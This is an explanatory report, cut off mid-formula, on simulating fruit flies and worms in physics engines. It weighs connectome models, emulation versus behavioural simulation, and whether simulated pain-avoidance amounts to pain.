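# Simulating a Small Animal's Behaviour, and Whether Simulated Pain-Avoidance Is Pain

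## The question and the terms it needs

Neuroscientists build computer models of small animals, mostly fruit flies and nematode worms, and run them in simulated bodies that move through simulated worlds. They do this mainly to find out how nervous systems produce behaviour. Because much animal behaviour serves to avoid harm, the models also raise the philosophical question of whether a program feels pain if it avoids harm the way an animal does.

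Suppose a simulated fruit fly steps on a hot patch of a simulated floor. It pulls its leg back, hurries off, and stays away from that spot for the rest of the run. The example is invented, but real flies behave similarly. *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila* (Jones, Sustar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a metal probe at 40 °C excites specific sensory neurons on the fly's abdomen. When the researchers used light to activate those neurons in engineered flies, the flies jumped and ran, and they avoided the lit part of the arena for at least 30 seconds after the light was turned off. Headless flies given the same stimulation kicked and groomed the abdomen but never walked away, so the escape depends on the brain.

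Someone watching the simulated fly on a screen might wonder whether it can be made with existing methods from engineering and neuroscience or needs a new discovery. They might also wonder how good a copy it is, and whether the patch hurt it. A program that moves like a fly, but for reasons no fly shares, is only a behavioural simulation. An emulation also reproduces the causal workings of the fly's nervous system.

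Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Simões, Levy and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and plasticity in Drosophila heat avoidance*, filmed flies making sharp U-turns at the border between a floor tile at 25 °C and a hotter one. They then designed a simulated vehicle with two heat sensors wired to two motors, and used an evolutionary algorithm to set its eight adjustable numbers. The follow-up paper, *Rapid threat assessment in the Drosophila thermosensory system*, describes the vehicle as lacking a "brain". It still came close to the flies' basic way of steering out of the heat, so that part of the behaviour was easy to build. But it was an incomplete copy of a fly, because real flies also learned quickly and coped with new conditions that the vehicle could not handle. Nobody offered its steering as evidence about whether the vehicle or the fly feels anything.

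### Sensing, moving and the loop between them

An animal's movements change what its senses receive, which in turn changes how it moves next. This is called a closed loop. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) traces the signal from the environment to the sensors, through the sensory neurons into the rest of the nervous system, out through the motor neurons to the muscles (or to motors that replace them), and then to the body, which acts on the environment again. On the hot patch, heat raises a sensor's activity, the nervous system turns that activity into a command, and the leg lifts. The foot is then cooler, so the sensor's activity falls and the next command is different.

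Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026), in *The embodied brain*, distinguish two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop runs between the nervous system and the body, as when a leg sends back signals about its position while it is still moving. The outer loop runs between the body and its surroundings. A recording of a fly's movements has neither loop, so it won't change course if someone moves the hot patch into its path. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, replayed a simulated fly's own leg commands with its senses switched off. The fly reached 2% of the odour sources in its arenas, compared with 95% when the loop was intact.

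A computer has to simulate this continuous exchange in steps. In the simulated fly described in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the program calculates the brain's response to its input, runs the body for 15 milliseconds, and passes the new sensory state back to the brain. The company concedes that updating every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

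The simulated body runs in a physics engine, a program that calculates, in small time steps, how solid parts move when forces act on them. Most current fly models use an engine called MuJoCo. To build the model in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, 2025), the team took a female fly apart, imaged the pieces under a microscope and reconstructed the body as 67 parts with 102 independent ways of moving. The engine advances about a tenth of a millisecond at a time because the wings beat some 200 times a second. It handles gravity, collisions and the grip of the feet, and approximates air forces with a formula that the team adjusted until the model hovered stably. On one processor core, 10 milliseconds of simulated walking took about 69 milliseconds to compute, and 10 milliseconds of simulated flight took about 420.

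Engines of this kind calculate forces, so a modeller who wants a hot patch has to assign temperatures to places and write a rule that turns the temperature at a sensor into a signal. The spatial detail needed depends on the animal. Simões and colleagues calculated the air temperature at the height of a fly's antennae, 0.7 millimetres above the floor, and found that the two antennae, 0.3 millimetres apart, often differ in temperature by nearly 1 °C at the edge of a hot tile. Differences that small decide which way the fly turns, so a model that gave the whole head one temperature would leave out the cue.

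### Where the commands come from

A simulated body does nothing until its controller sends it commands. The controller is the part that turns sensory input into movement, and any deciding happens there.

An engineer can write a controller by hand as explicit rules, such as "if the temperature at a foot passes 40 °C, lift the leg and turn away." Reinforcement learning replaces the rules with trial and error. An artificial neural network starts by sending more or less random commands, a score called the reward rises or falls with the results, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that commands that led to high scores become more likely. A designer would subtract points for every moment spent on the hot patch. Imitation learning instead trains the network to reproduce recordings of the animal.

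In practice, people combine these methods. Vaxenburg and colleagues trained their walking controller by reinforcement learning, but they rewarded it for imitation. The reward was highest when the simulated fly followed a real fly's path and moved its limbs the same way. They used about 64 minutes of recorded walking, and training took roughly a billion simulation steps.

The controller can also be a model of the animal's own nervous system. Minnick and colleagues did this for the fly without training the model. They took the connections from a map of one animal and kept every setting of an earlier brain model at its published value.

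Any of these controllers might produce the same footage of a fly leaving a hot patch, but heat would play a different part in each. With the hand-written rule, the fly leaves when a number crosses a threshold. With reinforcement learning, the penalty shapes the network during training, and the finished network can run without computing it. A network trained on film of flies on a hot plate could reproduce their limb movements without receiving any temperature signal. In a working model of the fly's nervous system, heat would excite the counterparts of the fly's heat-sensing neurons, and the activity would spread from there. Much of the dispute about simulated pain is over whether these differences matter.

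### Wiring diagrams and their size

The map Minnick and colleagues used is a connectome, which records an animal's neurons and the synapses, or contact points, between them. Making one destroys the brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

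A wiring diagram shows which neurons are joined and by how many synapses, but leaves out the strength and speed of each connection and the chemistry surrounding it. "A wiring diagram is not a nervous system," Muñoz Arias writes. Modellers have to fill the gaps, commonly by treating each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs, slowly leaks the total away and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours depends on the chemical it releases, which software predicts from the images, sometimes wrongly. In the model that Minnick and colleagues ran, one large neuron that inhibits a real fly's smell-learning centre excites it instead, because the software predicted the wrong chemical.

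The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons in its whole body. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports 139,255 neurons in the completed FlyWire map of an adult fruit fly's brain. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) reports on the order of a hundred million synapses in the fly's brain. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. The number of neurons increases roughly 500-fold from worm to fly, and again from fly to mouse.

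These figures are a little less certain than they look. The fly also has a nerve cord, similar to a spinal cord, and two recent maps, one of a female and one of a male, cover the brain and cord together. Muñoz Arias took 155,858 neurons from the female map. Minnick and colleagues took 172,433 cells from the same map, including 6,404 that the map's table labels as something other than neurons. The male map has a similar number of neurons, 166,700, but 124 million synapses to the female's 41.8 million. This difference probably comes more from how the two teams detected synapses than from the sex of the fly.

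Mapping a connectome now costs much less per neuron than it once did. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome and around $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would still cost about $7 billion, and mouse neurons are bigger and harder to trace.

### Nociception, pain and sentience

A noxious stimulus is one that damages tissue or threatens to. For a fruit fly, Simões and colleagues place the start of the noxious range at about 35 °C, and 40 °C soon kills. Flies also avoid harmless warmth, so avoidance alone does not show that an animal has detected anything harmful. They turn back from a tile at 30 °C, but without their antennae they walk onto it. Flies without antennae still get off a 40 °C tile, by speeding up. How flies respond to heat also depends on the test. On the hot plate used in *Nerve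 injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization*, they barely tried to escape at temperatures up to 38 °C and made about three attempts a minute at 42 °C.

Nociception is the detection and processing of noxious stimuli by a nervous system, and it need not involve any feeling. In a note to a list of standard pain terms reproduced by PTBB, the Polish pain society, M. Devor points out that a nervous system may respond to a noxious stimulus with a change in blood pressure, or even with useful behaviour, without conscious pain.

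The standard definition of pain comes from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), which since 2020 has defined it as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with ...". Pain is therefore an unpleasant felt experience of the kind that injury normally causes. IASP adds in its accompanying notes that "pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons". If that holds for a living fly, activity in a simulated fly's heat sensor is not enough to show that the simulation feels pain either.

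The 1979 IASP definition of pain ended with "or described in terms of such damage", which seemed to require a creature that could describe things. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) recounts how a 14-member task force spent nearly two years on a replacement that would also fit infants and non-human animals. At one stage the task force replaced "unpleasant" with "aversive", thinking that "unpleasant" might not suit some species, but the final text restored the original word. The philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues told the task force that the old definition confused what it is to be in pain with how to tell whether someone is. The new definition covers only what it is to be in pain. It allows that an animal unable to communicate may be in pain, but gives no test for finding out.

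Computers aren't in the definition either. The "resembling" clause covers people who hurt without any discernible injury, so a simulated fly's lack of tissue to damage does not rule out pain under this definition, but the definition does require an experience.

Philosophers use the term phenomenal consciousness for having any experience at all, such as seeing red or tasting salt. Muehlhauser (2017), in the *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, calls it "subjective experience". Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, which Muehlhauser calls valenced experience. Whatever feels pain is therefore sentient, and whatever is sentient is conscious. The reverse does not hold in either case. Muehlhauser describes an imaginary character, Phenumb, who is conscious but has no feelings about whether his desires are met, and an animal could conceivably feel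 hunger as bad but feel nothing when injured. Muehlhauser also considers a short program that keeps adding to a variable named "my_pain". A programmer may likewise label a quantity "pain" in a simulated animal's source code for convenience, so the label alone does not show that the animal feels pain.

Pain-avoidance is the whole pattern of behaviour by which an animal escapes harm, limits it and learns from it. Devor notes that scientists who study animals say "nociception" instead of "pain" to avoid implying that the animal felt anything. That caution is sound, but nociception is a process in a nervous system, and a simulated fly run by hand-written rules doesn't have even a simulated nervous system, though it may leave a hot patch as promptly as a real fly. The term "pain-avoidance" includes the word "pain" because pain usually drives such behaviour in humans, but it leaves open what drives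 the behaviour in a fly or a program. Jones and colleagues conclude that adult flies meet several of the criteria researchers commonly use for pain, including dedicated sensory neurons for harm, pathways from those neurons to the brain, and lasting avoidance. In this report's terms, they found nociception and pain-avoidance. They describe the behaviour as consistent with the experience of pain, which is a weaker claim than that the flies were in pain.

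## What makes a simulation faithful

Webb (2001) points out in *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?* that modellers use "realistic" to mean detailed, accurate, or relevant to biology, and that a model can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a simulated fly might leave a hot patch exactly as a real fly does but resemble it in no other way, and its builders could still call it "realistic".

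If the builders have film of flies on one particular floor, the simulated fly may do what those flies did. It may also do what flies do on a floor with two hot patches, which nobody filmed until the program was complete. It may respond to interventions as flies do. For example, removing the simulated antennae should send the simulated fly onto a 30 °C tile, as it does real flies. Cutting nerves, giving drugs and switching on single neurons with light allow many more such tests. All of these test behavioural match, which is whether the simulation does what the animal does. Mechanistic match is agreement between the inner processes that produce the behaviour in the simulation and in the animal. A simulation may also match one particular fly, with its own wiring and past, or only flies in general.

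A simulation can match an animal's behaviour well without showing how the animal produces it. Webb describes a robot that researchers ran in the Sahara to find out how desert ants use landmarks to return to a place. In one version the robot stored a full snapshot of the view and compared it with what it saw later. In another it stored only an average of the directions to the landmarks. The robot found its way back with both methods, so an ant's success at the same task does not show which one the ant uses.

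### Marr's three levels

"The same mechanism" can mean several things. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can explain a device that processes information, and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the machine computes and why. The cash register adds, because addition fits people's expectations that buying nothing costs nothing and that the order of the items doesn't change the total. The middle level is how it adds, which includes how it represents numbers and what procedure it follows, such as starting with the right-hand digits and carrying. The bottom level is the physical machinery. A child may add by the same procedure as the cash register, using very different machinery.

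For the fly on the hot patch, the top level might be keeping the body out of damaging heat. The fly could do this by comparing its two antennae and turning towards the cooler side, or by turning back whenever the temperature is higher than it was a moment ago. Either procedure could run on neurons or on a chip, so a computer simulation can match the fly's procedure but never its hardware. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, by Marr and Poggio, describes an earlier scheme with an extra level between procedure and hardware, for the mechanisms that carry the procedure out. That level is useful for thinking about brain models because a program without real neurons could still reproduce which neurons do the comparing.

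Marr also explains how behaviour can sometimes reveal the procedure behind it. Different procedures may give the same results under easy conditions but "fail in radically different ways" when they are pushed to their limits or lack information they need. Marr and Poggio used evidence of this kind, from experiments on human vision, to reject their first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes.

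Webb gives an example from human movement. When people draw curves, a regular formula relates the speed of the hand to how tight the curve is, and some researchers thought the nervous system might apply this formula directly. Others programmed a robot arm without the formula, giving each joint simple wave-like targets to follow. The arm's movements fit the formula for small patterns but deviated from it for larger ones, and so did people's. The shared deviation is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the shared fit, because a system that applied the formula directly would not be expected to deviate from it.

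### Webb's seven dimensions

Webb, who builds robot crickets, describes seven dimensions on which models of animals differ. Relevance is whether the model yields hypotheses biologists can test. Level is the scale of the model's basic units, from molecules to societies, and Webb distinguishes this from Marr's levels. Generality is how many kinds of animal the model covers, and abstraction is how much it leaves out. Structural accuracy is how well the model's mechanisms reflect the animal's, and performance match is how closely its behaviour matches the animal's. Medium is what the model is made of, usually software or motors, though one team fitted a robot with the antennae of real moths.

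This report calls structural accuracy "mechanistic match" and performance match "behavioural match". The other dimensions are mainly there to avoid confusing either of them with something else. For instance, Webb cites a complaint that researchers who model trees assume a complicated, detailed model is accurate and never check whether the details are right. Building a model out of neurons doesn't make it accurate either. Webb remarks that most robots that run on artificial neural networks have little to do with understanding biology.

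Most modellers still treat a good behavioural match as some evidence about the mechanism. Webb reconstructs their reasoning as follows: if a model matches the animal better than any rival does, and such similar behaviour seems unlikely to come from completely different causes, then the match supports the hypothesis behind the model. A mismatch can be more decisive. Researchers ruled out the hypothesis that lobsters track a smell by comparing its strength at their two antennules from instant to instant, because a robot using this method failed to match the lobsters' behaviour in their own test tank.

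A good match with the animal's behaviour is weaker evidence that a model is faithful if the builders tuned the model until it matched. Webb warns that tuning can hide substantial errors. It is also much less surprising that an inaccurate model matches when its builders adjusted it to do so.

*Can robots without Hebbian plasticity make good models of adaptive behaviour?* (2001), a reply to Webb, sets a far stricter standard. It requires every variable and mechanism in the model to have a real counterpart, so the inputs must model known sensor fields and the outputs must model coordinated muscle signals. This standard would exclude many models that have taught biologists something, including the two-wheeled robots, but it is about right as a description of full mechanistic match.

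### Simulation and emulation

The usual distinction between simulation and emulation comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a report on the prospects for copying human brains. The report takes the word "emulation" from computer science, where a program emulates a different machine by reproducing its low-level functions.

They make the distinction exact in a footnote. The original system has a state x(t) at each moment. A rule f takes that state and the current input I and gives the next state:

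x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

A second rule, g, turns the state into output, O(t) = g(x(t)). For a fly, f would describe how each neuron's activity changes over time, and g would describe the commands that reach the muscles. The model has its own state X(t), update rule F and output rule G. It simulates the original if, from a given starting state, it produces the same outputs for the same series of inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the original if F is also the same rule as f when the states of the model and the original are paired one to one. Sandberg and Bostrom add that in an emulation the similar outputs must not be due to the form of G.

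The main argument for emulation is that it can guarantee matching behaviour even in situations nobody has recorded. If the model and the original start in matching states and follow the same rule, their states will keep matching, whatever inputs they both receive. If their output rules also agree, their behaviour will match too. A model fitted to recordings has no such guarantee, because many different rules agree on any finite set of recordings but disagree elsewhere.

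Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, just as film of a walking fly contains too little to determine the state of the fly's brain.

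The argument is valid, but its premises are hard to satisfy because someone has to find f, which a wiring diagram doesn't supply. In MIRI's *Randal A Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), Koene, who took part in the workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's report, objects that the report deals almost exclusively with acquiring the brain's structure. He says it does not explicitly address system identification, which means working out the rules of an unknown system. In practice, modellers often estimate the missing numbers by fitting them to recordings of neural activity. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, passive recordings are often not enough to determine those numbers, so experimenters also need to disturb the system and see what happens. An emulation with fitted numbers may therefore go wrong in new situations for the same reason as any other fitted model, although the real wiring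 rules out many wrong rules before the fitting begins.

The argument also requires a level of detail at which the rule is complete, meaning that it needs no information from finer levels. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Engineers can predict what a computer will do from its logic operations without tracking the electric currents, but nobody can predict the large-scale motion of a turbulent fluid without also calculating the small-scale motion. If brains lack scale separation at every scale we could practically simulate, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

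Even a correct emulation won't behave exactly like the original, because as few as three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny initial differences growing into large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept an emulation that stays within the range expected of the original, given the same noise. A fair test therefore compares many runs of the simulation with the behaviour of many animals.

### How much detail, and what counts as success

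Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, each finer than the one before. Level 1 models the brain as high-level information processing, and level 2 as connected regions. Level 3 models the average activity of neurons or groups of neurons. Level 4 adds the firing of individual neurons, level 5 the ion channels and voltages in their membranes, and level 6 the concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules. The remaining levels range from proteins through single molecules to quantum interactions at level 11. The simple threshold units in many current fly models belong to level 4.

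In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, the consensus was that emulating a human brain would need a resolution somewhere between levels 4 and 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two suspected that elements of level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. These were guesses, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, which biological details a faithful emulation needs is still a central unresolved question. They propose answering it through experiments in worms, flies and zebrafish larvae.

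The 2008 report also lists success criteria for what the finished copy achieves. The list begins with a parts list, a complete scan and a database of the brain, none of which is an emulation yet. Criterion 3 requires a substantial range of the brain activity typical of the species, such as sleeping and waking states. Criterion 4 requires the species' full range of behaviour and learning. Criterion 5 requires the characteristic activity of one particular brain, so someone familiar with the animal should be able to recognise it. Criterion 6 has three parts: filling a person's social role, having the same subjective experiences, and being the same person.

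Whether a simulated fly feels pain belongs under the second part of Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion 6, which they call "mind emulation". They do not examine it, and they think it is not obvious how far reproducing species-typical or individual behaviour would also reproduce experience.

Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" by its ingredients, such as how accurate the wiring is, what share of the neurons it includes and whether connections can change. A model that meets this minimum is only a candidate for a good copy. How well its predictions match the animal is a separate, quantitative question, and a bad emulation could easily predict behaviour less well than a good behavioural simulation.

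### A worm's brain in a fly's body

A simulation can reproduce an animal's behaviour without reproducing the mechanism behind it. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm nervous system to a simulated fly body and got it to walk like a fly.

The model was based on the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, with all 302 neurons. The strength of each connection depended on the number of synapses, and whether it was excitatory or inhibitory depended on the sending neuron's transmitter. Most worm neurons don't fire in all-or-nothing spikes, so the simulated neurons had smoothly varying activity. The body was a fly in the MuJoCo physics engine, with 42 actuators that moved the joints of its six legs and 148 sensors that measured the angles of the legs and body and how fast those angles changed.

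The team then connected the two. They mixed the 148 sensor signals at random and fed the mixtures to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what those neurons do in a worm, so a cell that normally detects chemicals might receive a blend of leg angles. They did not train this input mapping. An artificial neural network, the decoder, turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs, passing it through a bottleneck of 16 numbers. They trained the decoder by reinforcement learning, with the whole loop running, to imitate the joint movements of real walking flies. The settings of the worm network stayed fixed throughout.

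Brunton and colleagues simulated a fly's body controlled by a worm's nervous system. It walked with very realistic joint angles and leg coordination, even though worms have no legs and move by wiggling, and a fly's legs have more motor neurons than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues call their creation "scientifically meaningless" and say that it reveals nothing about either animal. In their view, it isn't an emulation because an emulation must preserve the biological meaning of its parts.

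They conclude that reinforcement learning can fit complicated behaviour even when the biology built into the model is incomplete or wrong, and that an unrealistic interface can make a whole model meaningless even if the brain and the body are each accurate. The decoder is part of what Sandberg and Bostrom's footnote calls G, the output rule, and the outputs look right because of G. The decoder is also a stand-in, an engineered component that does a job the simulated nervous system fails to do.

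The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Brunton posted the work in response to Eon Systems' announcement two weeks earlier that it had "uploaded" a fly brain.

#### What the reviewers objected to

The three reviewers whose reports eLife published with *The digital sphinx* welcomed its warning but wanted more evidence for it. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network could have worked as well as the worm network, but they didn't test this. Their claim draws on reservoir computing, where engineers leave a random network unchanged and train only the part that reads its activity. The first reviewer asked them to replace the worm connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some other simple system, and see whether the fly still walked. The reviewer suspected that reproducing a stretch of walking might be an easy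 task that many controllers could manage.

Two reviewers doubted that the sphinx is as meaningless as its makers claim. Worms undulate, so their nervous systems produce rhythms, and the decoder might have passed such a rhythm on to the legs. Brunton and colleagues instead attribute the cycles in the simulated neurons to the body, whose stepping sent cyclic signals into the network. Cutting the feedback from the body would help to decide between these explanations. If the rhythm did come from the worm's wiring, the method may not work as well for behaviour that isn't rhythmic. The third reviewer expected visual navigation, for example, to be harder to produce with a worm connectome.

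That reviewer also asked what would have happened if the team had not known from the start that their model was absurd. If they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly, could they have determined from the trained model whether it was meaningful?

#### The case for learned interfaces

The first reviewer mentions a reasonable defence of training the interfaces. An animal's nervous system is tuned extensively as the animal develops, and reinforcement learning can substitute for that tuning. Nobody has measured how activity in most motor neurons translates into force at a joint, so modellers need some substitute for those measurements. Brunton and colleagues accept that a model with unrealistic parts can be useful if it makes testable predictions.

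The weak point in the comparison is that the sphinx's decoder learned from film of adult walking, which a developing fly doesn't have. An interface would be easier to defend if its builders trained it on a few behaviours, froze it, and then showed that it produced others correctly. The advocates' other answer is that the sphinx proves only that training can make the wiring irrelevant. They can check whether training has done so in a particular model.

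### Rewired controls

To check a simulated nervous system, the modeller shuffles the connections in a copy and puts this rewired control through the same procedure as the original. If the control behaves just as well, the behaviour doesn't depend on the real wiring. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist who did not work on the sphinx, told The Transmitter that this was the important control for others in the field.

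If a model is trained, its rewired copy must be trained the same way. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) reports such a comparison, in which a controller with the fly's real wiring learned faster and steered better than rewired and random ones. This is evidence against the idea that any network would have done equally well. It is weaker evidence that the trained controller uses the fly's own mechanism for walking, because wiring can make a network easier to train without doing the same job it does in the animal.

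A cleaner design involves no training. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated the parts of two fly nerve cords that control the legs. They sent signals in only through two neurons that start forward walking in real flies, and read the output only from the motor neurons. They compared each real network with six families of rewired ones. The loosest family kept little more than the total number of connections. Others also kept the number of connections between types of cell, or the number going into and out of each neuron. The strictest kept the number between groups of neurons that share a leg and a developmental origin. Every network got the same search for its best overall settings, so that tuning would not favour the real one.

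Comparing the families shows how much structure a behaviour depends on. If even the loosest family reproduces the behaviour, almost any network of that size and density can produce it. If the strictest family fails, the behaviour depends on more specific connections than that family preserves. Guan and colleagues found both outcomes in the same model. Many rewired networks produced a stronger rhythm than the real ones, but none alternated opposing muscles as strongly. Even a lifelike walking rhythm in a connectome model is therefore poor evidence that the wiring matters.

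Rewiring can also change more than the experimenter intended. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, simulated foraging animals whose brains were a compressed fly connectome. In the real wiring, 0.012% of the output of the smell receptors went straight to the neurons that command movement. Two standard ways of shuffling the wiring raised this to more than 10%, which gave the rewired animals a short cut from smelling to steering. They evolved into better foragers than the animals with real wiring. When Park shuffled only the interior and left the sensory and motor connections alone, the average difference nearly disappeared. The short cut explained most of the difference, but someone who saw only the first comparison might have concluded that the fly's wiring is worse than random wiring.

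In a complementary approach, Minnick and colleagues ran the connectome as read, without training it, and recorded where it agreed with known biology and where it failed. This approach allows many tests by intervention, because biologists already know what single types of neuron do in the fly. An earlier brain model with its settings fixed in advance predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions. A trained decoder has no parts that correspond to particular neurons in the fly, so nobody can test it this way.

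### Copying one animal

A simulation of a generic fly or worm could meet every standard described so far. Jeff Kaufman proposed a test for copying an individual animal in his 2014 post *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*. He was responding to news stories that researchers had uploaded a nematode into a robot.

Worms can learn to seek out a temperature at which they have found food. They grow no new neurons or connections to do this, so Kaufman concludes that they must change the strengths of their existing connections. The simulations of the time kept those strengths fixed, so they could not learn. Their builders had searched for strengths that produced wormlike movement rather than measuring them in a real worm, so the simulations were not copies of any particular worm.

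In Kaufman's test, researchers train two groups of worms to respond to the same stimulus in opposite ways. They then scan and simulate both groups, and present the simulated worms with a simulated version of the stimulus. If each simulated worm responds as its original did, that would be "good progress". Kaufman would also want to see the simulated worms learn something similar.

The test is a good one because a simulation can't pass it just by behaving like a typical worm. A generic worm would respond the same way every time, and a decoder trained on film of worms couldn't tell the groups apart, so the difference has to come from the scan. The test would be stricter if the modellers didn't know which group each worm belonged to. Even then, a pass would show only that one memory had been copied, and a program that looked for one telltale synapse might pass without emulating the rest of the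 worm.

Errors in the scan are another difficulty. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that, in the circuit that tracks a fly's heading, differences between reconstructions are comparable in size to differences between individual flies. Two simulated flies might therefore behave differently because two teams traced their neurons differently. One safeguard would be to reconstruct the same animal twice and see how much the two simulations differ.

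### A scale of faithfulness

The grades below apply to one behaviour at a time, because a simulation may walk well and learn badly.

| Grade | What matches | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behaviour in the situations that the builders recorded or trained on | Compare the simulation with the recordings |
| 2 | Behaviour in new situations | Stop adjusting the simulation, then put it and the animal in an arena that played no part in building it |
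| 3 | The effects of interventions | Remove, silence or activate the same part in both |
| 4 | The inner processes, at a stated level of detail | Compare inner activity with recordings from the animal, run rewired controls, and check that no stand-in produces the behaviour |
| 5 | One individual | Run Kaufman's test without telling the modellers how each animal was trained |

Higher grades are usually harder to reach, but a simulation can meet a higher grade and miss a lower one. For example, a correct copy of a fly's circuits in a badly built body might stumble on a floor where real flies walk easily. Grade 4 also means little without a stated level of detail, because a model could match the average activity of every neuron and still get the chemistry wrong.

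The simulated vehicle with two heat sensors meets grade 1 because it turns back from a hot tile, but it doesn't meet grade 2 because it could not handle new conditions. The digital sphinx meets grade 1 because it walks, but it cannot meet grade 3 because silencing one of its worm neurons doesn't correspond to anything anyone could do to a fly.

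## Behaviours that engineered perception and control can reproduce

A simulated body can do much of what a small animal does without any model of the animal's nervous system. The methods range from connecting two sensors to two motors, to training neural networks on an hour or more of film. Some come close to the animal's movements, while others only complete the same task.

### Steering by a stimulus

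In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots in Bristol and called them tortoises. Each had a light sensor, a shell that closed an electrical contact when it hit something, and a control circuit with two vacuum tubes. A tortoise wandered until it detected a light, drove towards it, and turned away when the light became too bright. When its battery ran low it stopped turning away, so it drove into a brightly lit hutch and recharged.

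The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined even simpler machines in his book *Vehicles* (1984). One has two sensors at the front and a motor on each side. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, a stimulus on the right speeds up the right wheel and the vehicle turns left, away from the stimulus. With the wires crossed, it turns towards the stimulus and speeds up as it gets closer. Braitenberg called these behaviours fear and aggression, and argued that people who watch a machine only from the outside tend to overestimate its complexity. The simulated vehicle described earlier, which steered out of the heat as flies do, is of this type.

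A female cricket walks towards the song of a male of her own species and ignores other songs. Webb's robot cricket, from the 1990s, reproduced this behaviour with a single mechanism, although the task seems to require two, one for recognising the song and another for locating it. The robot turned towards whichever ear's signal crossed a threshold first. This worked only if the gaps between syllables suited the circuit, so the robot ignored the wrong songs.

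Current simulations steer in much the same way, but with better bodies. *NeuroMechFly v2* (Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated fruit fly from the Swiss university EPFL, with 721 units in each compound eye and odour sensors on its antennae and mouthparts. In one test, the fly followed a black ball along an S-shaped path. The controller found the centre of the dark patch in each eye and used a linear formula to convert the two directions into one command for the left legs and one for the right. In another test, the fly walked to an attractive odour while avoiding two aversive ones. The controller compared the strength of each odour on the left and right of the head, and gave attractive and aversive odours opposite signs. The fly completed both tasks, but the team did not compare its paths with those of real flies.

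### Walking

Walking is harder to produce because six legs have to take turns. Wang-Chen and colleagues filmed a fly walking down a narrow corridor, marked its joints by hand in 0.3 seconds of the film, and made a standard step for each pair of legs. Each simulated leg moves like a fly's because the controllers play back these copied steps. The controllers determine only when each leg steps, how large the step is and whether it runs forwards or backwards.

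The team compared three ways of coordinating the legs:

- **Oscillators.** Each leg has a simulated oscillator, modelled on nerve circuits that produce a rhythm without rhythmic input. The six oscillators are coupled so that three legs swing while the other three stand.
- **Rules.** There is no built-in rhythm. A swinging leg stops the leg in front of it from lifting, and a leg near the end of its stance prompts the leg behind it to lift.
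- **Hybrid.** The oscillators set the rhythm, but two reflexes adjust a leg that has dropped into a gap or hit something while swinging.

Each controller had 20 runs of 1.5 seconds on each of four floors. The oscillators and the hybrid were fastest on the flat floor. On floors with gaps and raised blocks, the oscillators did worse than the rules, while the hybrid stayed fast.

Simulated adhesion in the feet also helped the fly climb, sometimes past the vertical. Without it, the fly slipped on slopes as gentle as 30°. Nobody knows how a real fruit fly unsticks its feet so easily, so the simulation switches the adhesion off whenever a leg swings.

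### From recorded joint angles to a walking controller

Imitation learning, the method that made the digital sphinx walk, replaces the stored step with a network that learns to produce the movements. Trial and error alone can also produce complex behaviour, but the review *Embodied sensorimotor control* warns that the results may look unnatural. In *MIMIC-MJX*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe free software that trains a controller for any animal, given a simulated body and enough film of the animal. They used it on a fly, a rat, a worm, a stick insect and a mouse's foreleg.

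The fly recordings come from several cameras that film flies at 300 frames a second as they walk on a ball that spins beneath them. Software finds the same points on the body in every frame and combines the camera views to calculate each point's position in three dimensions. The ball's rotation shows how far the fly would have travelled on the ground.

The software then has to turn these points into joint angles. It looks for the set of angles q that puts the matching points on the simulated body as close as possible to the observed ones, by minimising

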